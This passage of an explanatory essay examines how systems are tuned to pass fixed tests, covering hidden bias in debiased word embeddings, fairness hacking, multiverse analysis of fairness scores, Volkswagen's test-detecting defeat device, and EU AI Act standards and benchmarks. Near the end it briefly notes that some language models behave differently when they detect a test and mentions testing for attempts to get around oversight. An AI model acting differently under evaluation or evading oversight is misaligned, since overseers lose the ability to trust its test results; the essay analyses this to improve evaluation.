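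They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embeddings and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters by distance alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy in either test.

| Method | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
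|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hid the bias from the measure. This is narrow adaptation, since the developers defined bias by the gender direction and removed little else. The experiments show that a system built on these embeddings could still pick up stereotypes, for example when ranking CVs, but they don't test whether any system did.

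### Internal measures and behaviour

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared bias in embeddings with bias in applications that use them. They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which tests, for instance, whether career words lie closer to male words and family words closer to female ones. They increased the bias in some embeddings and reduced it in others, then trained hundreds of models for two tasks in English or Spanish.

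The first task, run only in English, was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may wrongly link "she" to the nurse. The second task was to detect hate speech. For both tasks, the measure was the difference between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

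No correlation held across all the conditions. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with application bias for word2vec embeddings and no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. For recall in English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the researchers altered finished embeddings but negative when they altered the training text. Lowering the WEAT score could therefore increase the application's bias, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

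The tests disagreed partly because they measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison after taking the words for WEAT from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could produce a gap of about 0.1 in the application's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

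Using the same material for both tests can create agreement too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation, reported in earlier work, between internal and application measures computed on the same dataset. When the internal measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application measure. Some of the original agreement may have come from the shared dataset, just as two questionnaires can agree partly because they use the same format.

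### Explicit and implicit tests

Today's chatbots usually avoid openly prejudiced answers, so explicit tests detect little bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 questions from the bias benchmark BBQ that didn't contain enough information to answer, and it correctly said so 98% of the time. They then tested GPT-4 and seven other models with prompts based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology.

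A prompt might give the model a list of school subjects and ask it to write "girl" or "boy" after each. The score adds two shares, the share of the "girl" subjects that are humanities and the share of the "boy" subjects that are sciences, and subtracts 1. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl", and the reverse to "boy":

$$\frac57+\frac57-1\approx 0.43$$

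A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete match with the stereotype. Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes across the eight models.

They also asked the models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models made biased decisions for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker. When GPT-4 answered both kinds of question, each one-point rise in its implicit score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. But it answered them one after the other in a single prompt, so its word choices may have influenced its decision. GPT-4 also showed less bias when it judged one person at a time than when it had to assign two people to two roles.

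Researchers disagree about what implicit tests measure. Bai and colleagues acknowledge mixed findings on whether such tests predict behaviour in both people and language models. The human test uses reaction times, while the chatbot version uses which words the model writes, so the scores aren't comparable. Bai and colleagues also don't necessarily want models to score zero, since a model may need knowledge of a stereotype to recognise it.

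Another reason for caution is that the prompt asks for one of two words each time, so the model may treat it as a word game about common associations. Some of the strongest racial results also came from the words "black" and "dark", which have negative uses unrelated to race, and the bias was weaker with African names. A model that assigned words at random would score about zero, but for these reasons the biased decisions are better evidence of possible harm than the associations alone.

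Later work has not settled the matter. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that explicit and implicit bias often diverge and that reducing explicit bias may leave implicit bias unchanged. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds that associations do not reliably predict decisions. It also cites a survey in which lower scores on the stereotype tests StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs sometimes came with changes in a model's general language ability, which makes the apparent improvement hard to interpret.

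### Choosing the most flattering result

When formulations disagree, a developer can publish only the favourable ones. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give the result they want. In one form the paper describes, a developer keeps one metric and searches through personal attributes, such as age or marital status. In the other, the developer keeps one attribute and searches through metrics.

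Meding and Hagendorff applied twelve fairness metrics to a model that predicts patients' use of health care from an American survey. For race, four metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against black people. For widowhood, two metrics indicated bias in one direction and ten in the other. In a simulation where they made predictions much more accurate for one group than for another, three of the twelve metrics still showed no significant bias. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side in the COMPAS dispute of fairness hacking, but they use the case to show how much a finding of bias depends on the choice of metric.

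Searching through attributes produces false alarms. If a developer tests 1,000 random attributes at the usual 5% level, about 50 will appear to show bias by chance. The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The health-care data had 134 attributes, and the table shows the difference between racial groups before and after this correction.

| Metric | Difference | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
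|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity (the share of true cases the model finds) | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Demographic parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

After the correction, only the difference in demographic parity is clearly distinguishable from zero. The paper's text lists the error rate instead, which doesn't match its intervals. The correction prevents false accusations, but a developer who wants to look fair could exploit it by adding irrelevant attributes until a real difference stops being significant. The corrected interval for equal opportunity is still consistent with a gap of 33 points, so it isn't evidence of fairness.

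Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes and metrics in advance, explaining the choice, and publishing uncertainty intervals. They doubt that developers should always report every metric, because some may not suit the application and the results can contradict each other.

### Multiverse analysis

A developer can also change the result without changing the metric. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) studied this with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers list the choices they could have made, run every combination and report all the results. The models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. The fairness metric was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, the gap in true positive rate and the gap in false positive rate. It runs from 0 (perfectly fair by this measure) to 1.

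They combined nine design choices, such as the type of model and the treatment of income data, into 61,440 designs. They then evaluated each resulting model in 28 ways by varying three choices:

- They compared white people with everyone else, or compared all the racial groups separately and took the largest gap.
- They kept small racial groups in the test data or left them out.
- They used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only people in Los Angeles.

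For 94.51% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the main evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another.

These figures overstate how much reasonable evaluators would disagree. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out minority groups and included that option to show its effects. Very small groups probably also account for some of the variation. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data. When a group has only a few people in the test set, one prediction can change its error rate a lot. An evaluator using this method should leave out choices that nobody could defend and report the size of each group.

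The 61,440 designs are also useful for judging whether a conflict is unavoidable. Most had similar predictive performance (F1 score) but very different fairness scores, and the correlation between the two was only 0.149. A developer who claims that a fairer model must predict less well could search the designs for a counterexample. The developer would need to check its F1 score too, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has a perfect fairness score.

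The full analysis takes a lot of computation, but analysing a random 1% of the results identified nearly the same important design choices. Testing one finished model in 28 ways takes far less computation, since the developer can reuse its predictions. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results alongside the system. If the developer also names the main metric and evaluation in advance, as Meding and Hagendorff advise, readers can see whether the headline score is typical or one of the most favourable.

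## What happens when a law accepts a fixed test as proof?

When a law accepts a fixed test as proof, manufacturers have a strong reason to make products that pass the test, whether or not those products do what the law intended. Passing an emissions test gives a carmaker the right to sell the car, which is a bigger reward than the reputation a developer gains by picking a flattering fairness metric. Diesel cars are the best-documented case, and the European Union's AI Act may create similar incentives.

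### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, on equipment that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a public driving cycle, which is a fixed sequence of speeds. The American city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and simulates a 17.77-kilometre journey at an average of 34 km/h.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen's engine software used this knowledge. They studied the software and technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. They couldn't be certain the documents were authentic, but the key functions described in them matched the code.

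The software assumed that a test was under way until it could rule one out. It measured the time t since the car first exceeded a set speed, and the distance d it had covered. It also stored up to seven profiles, each with a lower and an upper limit on distance at every moment. The car stayed in test mode as long as at least one profile i satisfied

$$d_i^{\text{low}}(s)\le d(s)\le d_i^{\text{up}}(s)\quad\text{for every } s\le t$$

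One of the seven profiles closely matched FTP-75. The software switched to road mode once the car had strayed outside all seven. Staying in test mode during an ordinary drive was a tolerable error, but switching to road mode during a test would have exposed the company.

The two modes could differ in how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are air pollutants, but it produces more soot, which wears out a filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

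The number of stored profiles grew from none to seven across the software versions that Contag and colleagues compared. If a regulator had added another published test cycle, the company could therefore have stored a profile for that one too.

### Three cars on the road

Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues attached portable instruments to the exhausts and drove the cars on set routes in California. Their report doesn't name the cars, but West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU researchers help bust Volkswagen for pollution violations* identifies them as a BMW X5 and two Volkswagens,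 a Jetta and a Passat. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) attributes the two worst results to the Volkswagens.

The table shows average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| Test | Volkswagen A | Volkswagen B | BMW X5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | No result reported |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
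| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not driven |
| City, San Francisco | Not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| Country road, uphill and downhill | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the road, car A emitted 14 to 35 times the limit and car B 8 to 19 times. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports that the BMW passed, but it exceeded the limit almost tenfold on the hilly route. Its averages on the other routes were slightly above the limit.

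Thompson and colleagues had evidence against several innocent explanations. In the laboratory, the portable instruments measured 0.015 grams from car B and the laboratory's own equipment measured 0.018, so measurement error could hardly explain a result of 0.809. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests were also easier in one respect, because they began with a warm engine. FTP-75 includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions.

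A second laboratory cycle would have exposed only one of the Volkswagens. On a cycle called US06, car A emitted 58% more than the limit, but car B emitted 97% less. An evaluator who ran both cycles on car B would have got results that agreed but were misleading. Software could recognise either cycle from its fixed sequence of speeds, but the road tests had no such sequence.

The road results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be conserving the fluid it injects to remove NOx. They also limited their conclusions to the three cars. Proof came in September 2015, when Volkswagen admitted to regulators that it had used a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens emission controls outside the test. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*, the company pleaded guilty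 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements.

That admission covered 2.0-litre engines. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then checked whether the 3.0-litre diesels had the same problem. In a letter to the company, CARB (2015) described testing an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg on unconventional screening cycles as well as the standard ones. On 2 November 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that certain 3.0-litre models from 2014 to 2016 contained defeat devices. Less than three weeks later, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015), company officials told the agency that the issues extended to all 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2009 to 2016. Screening cycles that the manufacturer has not prepared for are the legal equivalent of the held-out tests discussed earlier.

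### Cheating and lawful tuning

A gap between laboratory and road results can arise without deception. As Contag and colleagues explain, American law defines a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. It makes exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially covers, for starting the engine, for emergency vehicles and for protecting the vehicle from damage or accidents. European law has a very similar definition.

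A manufacturer might fit a catalyst just large enough for the gentle acceleration in the official cycle. The car would then pollute more on a steep hill, even without software that reduces its emission controls there. This is narrow adaptation, but it doesn't obviously fit the definition of a defeat device. Volkswagen's software clearly did, because it weakened the controls as soon as it detected that the car wasn't being tested.

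Other cases are harder to classify. In the early 1990s, General Motors changed the fuel mixture in some Cadillacs when the air conditioning was on, to stop the engine from stalling. This produced extra carbon monoxide, which tests at the time did not measure because they took place with the air conditioning off. Despite the engineering reason for the change, the company had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than the European test cycle of about 20 minutes. They regard this as a defeat device. Fiat Chrysler had previously stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a test and met the limits on the only cycle that European law prescribed.

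Disputed cases seem to have been common. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. The manufacturers didn't hide their devices and claimed that the legal exceptions covered them. The figures therefore show that adaptation to the test was widespread, but not how much of it was illegal.

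*Catching Defeat Devices* (ICCT, 2019) gives investigators a seven-step method for telling the cases apart. They test the vehicle for suspicious changes in its emission controls, because outsiders have difficulty finding such changes in the computer code.

### Europe's road test

European regulators were preparing a road test before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data were also involved in the European Commission's working group on adding road tests to the approval process.

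The EU began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. It kept the laboratory test, with its NOx limit of 0.08 grams per kilometre, and multiplied that limit by a tolerance factor for the road test. The factor was 2.1 at first, which allowed 0.168 grams per kilometre. In 2020 it fell to 1.43, which allowed about 0.114 grams. The remaining margin was meant to cover the error of portable instruments.

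Both Volkswagens would have failed even the looser limit on every route in the table. Traffic and other drivers also make each trip different, so software can't just store the expected speeds. But European rules restrict the conditions of a valid test, including how much the route may climb. The BMW stayed within 0.114 grams on the motorway and in cities but emitted 0.409 grams on the hilly route. A car like that might pass an official road test and still pollute heavily in the mountains.

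### Standards under the AI Act

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. A developer who reads only this article can't tell which attacks to test against or how accurate the system must be.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The Commission asks European standards organisations to write them, then publishes references to them in the EU's *Official Journal*. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a system complying with such a standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, but evidence can rebut this "presumption of conformity". If suitable standards do not appear, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications instead.

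Roth and colleagues argue that this arrangement assumes, first, that every requirement has one or more metrics that accurately measure whether a system meets it, and second, that changing a system to satisfy a metric won't make the system worse overall. The digit classifier that resisted pixel noise but not rotation is a counterexample to the first assumption if the standard has only a pixel test. Luz de Araujo and Roth's question-answering model is a counterexample to the second, since training on behavioural tests alone ruined it for its main task.

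Roth and colleagues also expect compliance to protect companies from liability claims, which would strengthen the incentive to satisfy the standard narrowly. That part of their argument is weaker because it relies partly on a proposed AI Liability Directive that the Commission later withdrew.

The strength of the main argument depends on what the standards contain. The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to cover robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Suppose a standard for image classifiers required only 60% accuracy under one named pixel attack. Developers could train against that attack and then be presumed to comply with the law. A standard could instead require them to justify a threat model, test several unrelated kinds of image change and commission an adaptive attack. This would be harder to meet by training against one attack, but two assessors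 might reach different verdicts on the same system.

Article 15 gives some support for the broader kind of standard. It mentions attacks on training data, attacks on pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. If a standard tested only adversarial examples, the presumption of conformity would not extend to the other attacks. However, Article 15 doesn't require more than one formulation of any of these, so a standard could cover adversarial examples with a single attack.

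### Other duties in the Act

Developers of high-risk systems have duties beyond passing a test. Article 9 requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also consider how measures for one requirement affect the others. That duty weakens Roth and colleagues' claim that the Act does not address how adapting a system to a specification might affect the system overall. A developer who made a classifier robust to noise but useless on ordinary images would struggle to show that they had balanced the requirements.

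Article 72 requires monitoring after sale, which could work much like a road test because it uses evidence from real conditions. Monitoring could show that a hiring system rejects qualified women in use even though it met a fairness standard in testing. Article 82 also lets authorities demand corrective action for a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

These duties make the presumption less dangerous than it looks on its own, but they have weaknesses. The developer designs the monitoring and may choose metrics that already look good. A harmonised standard can also cover risk management, so a developer might satisfy that duty with well-ordered documents. Powers to act against a compliant system are useful only if someone finds the problem. American law prohibited defeat devices when Volkswagen sold cars with them, and discovering them still took years.

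AI systems may be harder for outsiders to test than cars. A university can measure the exhaust of any car it can drive, but it may not be able to get the hiring system a company uses, or data on the people it rejected. Some language models also behave differently when they detect a test. This can happen without anyone programming it, in which case a search of the code for something like Volkswagen's stored profiles would find nothing.

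Nobody can yet judge how these duties work together in practice, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

### The Code of Practice and public benchmarks

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of severe harm across the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how their developers can meet these rules. Developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but unlike following a harmonised standard, following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

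Developers need much more than one score to follow the Code. They should identify, assess and reduce risks, keep monitoring the model after release, and report serious incidents. The assessment covers a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its setting allows it to do). The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

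In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this is covered by popular public benchmarks. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the labels agreed well with those of human experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The table shows some of the totals, and a question could count towards several rows.

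| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
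| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different totals, such as 106,680 for hallucination.)

A developer could therefore publish good scores on all six benchmarks with almost no evidence about cyberattacks or loss of control. The benchmarks also provide less evidence than their large numbers of questions suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, where a wrong answer may only show that the model didn't know the fact. About 96% of the bias questions come from one benchmark, BBQ. Fifty thousand questions in a similar format test little more than one formulation of fairness, so any weakness in BBQ's method would affect nearly all of this evidence.

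Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks are not sufficient on their own to show compliance. The evidence supports this for the six benchmarks they chose, but it does not support the broader claim that nobody tests for the missing risks. They left out coding benchmarks and did not analyse SecureBio, although it is on their list of tests that companies use. They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, included simulated cyberattacks and attempts to get around oversight. But outsiders can't use confidential tests to compare models or check a company's claims, as they can with public benchmarks.

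### The case for a fixed test

A regulator has good reasons to want a fixed test. A company needs to know whether a product is legal before selling it. If an authority could invent a new attack after the sale and penalise any system that failed, even a careful developer could not be sure of complying. A duty to be "robust" therefore needs a stated threat model before anyone can enforce it. Contag and colleagues also point out that public, standardised conditions let an independent party run a test transparently and fairly.

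Road results are harder to compare. Volkswagen A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one motorway trip and 0.81 on another. The second trip included rush-hour traffic and an automatic cleaning of the soot filter, which raises emissions. Both results were far above the limit, but such differences could decide whether a car close to the limit passed. Fiat Chrysler raised a similar objection when West Virginia University tested two of its diesels. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company questioned which of the road results were comparable with official laboratory procedures. This is a reasonable question, although the company had an obvious interest in the answer. It also noted that a law firm preparing a case against it appeared to have paid for the tests.

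A fixed test can also save time and money. ICCT's 97 trips took more than 140 hours, whereas FTP-75 takes about half an hour. A small company may be unable to afford an adaptive attack on its AI system for every update.

These are good arguments for keeping a fixed test, but not for treating it as sufficient proof. The laboratory results strengthened the case against Volkswagen, because they showed that its cars could meet the limit when the controls were fully on. Europe's approach to diesel cars is a reasonable model for AI standards. It keeps the laboratory test for comparison, adds a test whose details vary, and sets the tolerance in advance. A robustness standard could combine a published set of attacks with a smaller number of secret or adaptive ones, and set in advance how much lower a system's score may be on the second group than on the first.
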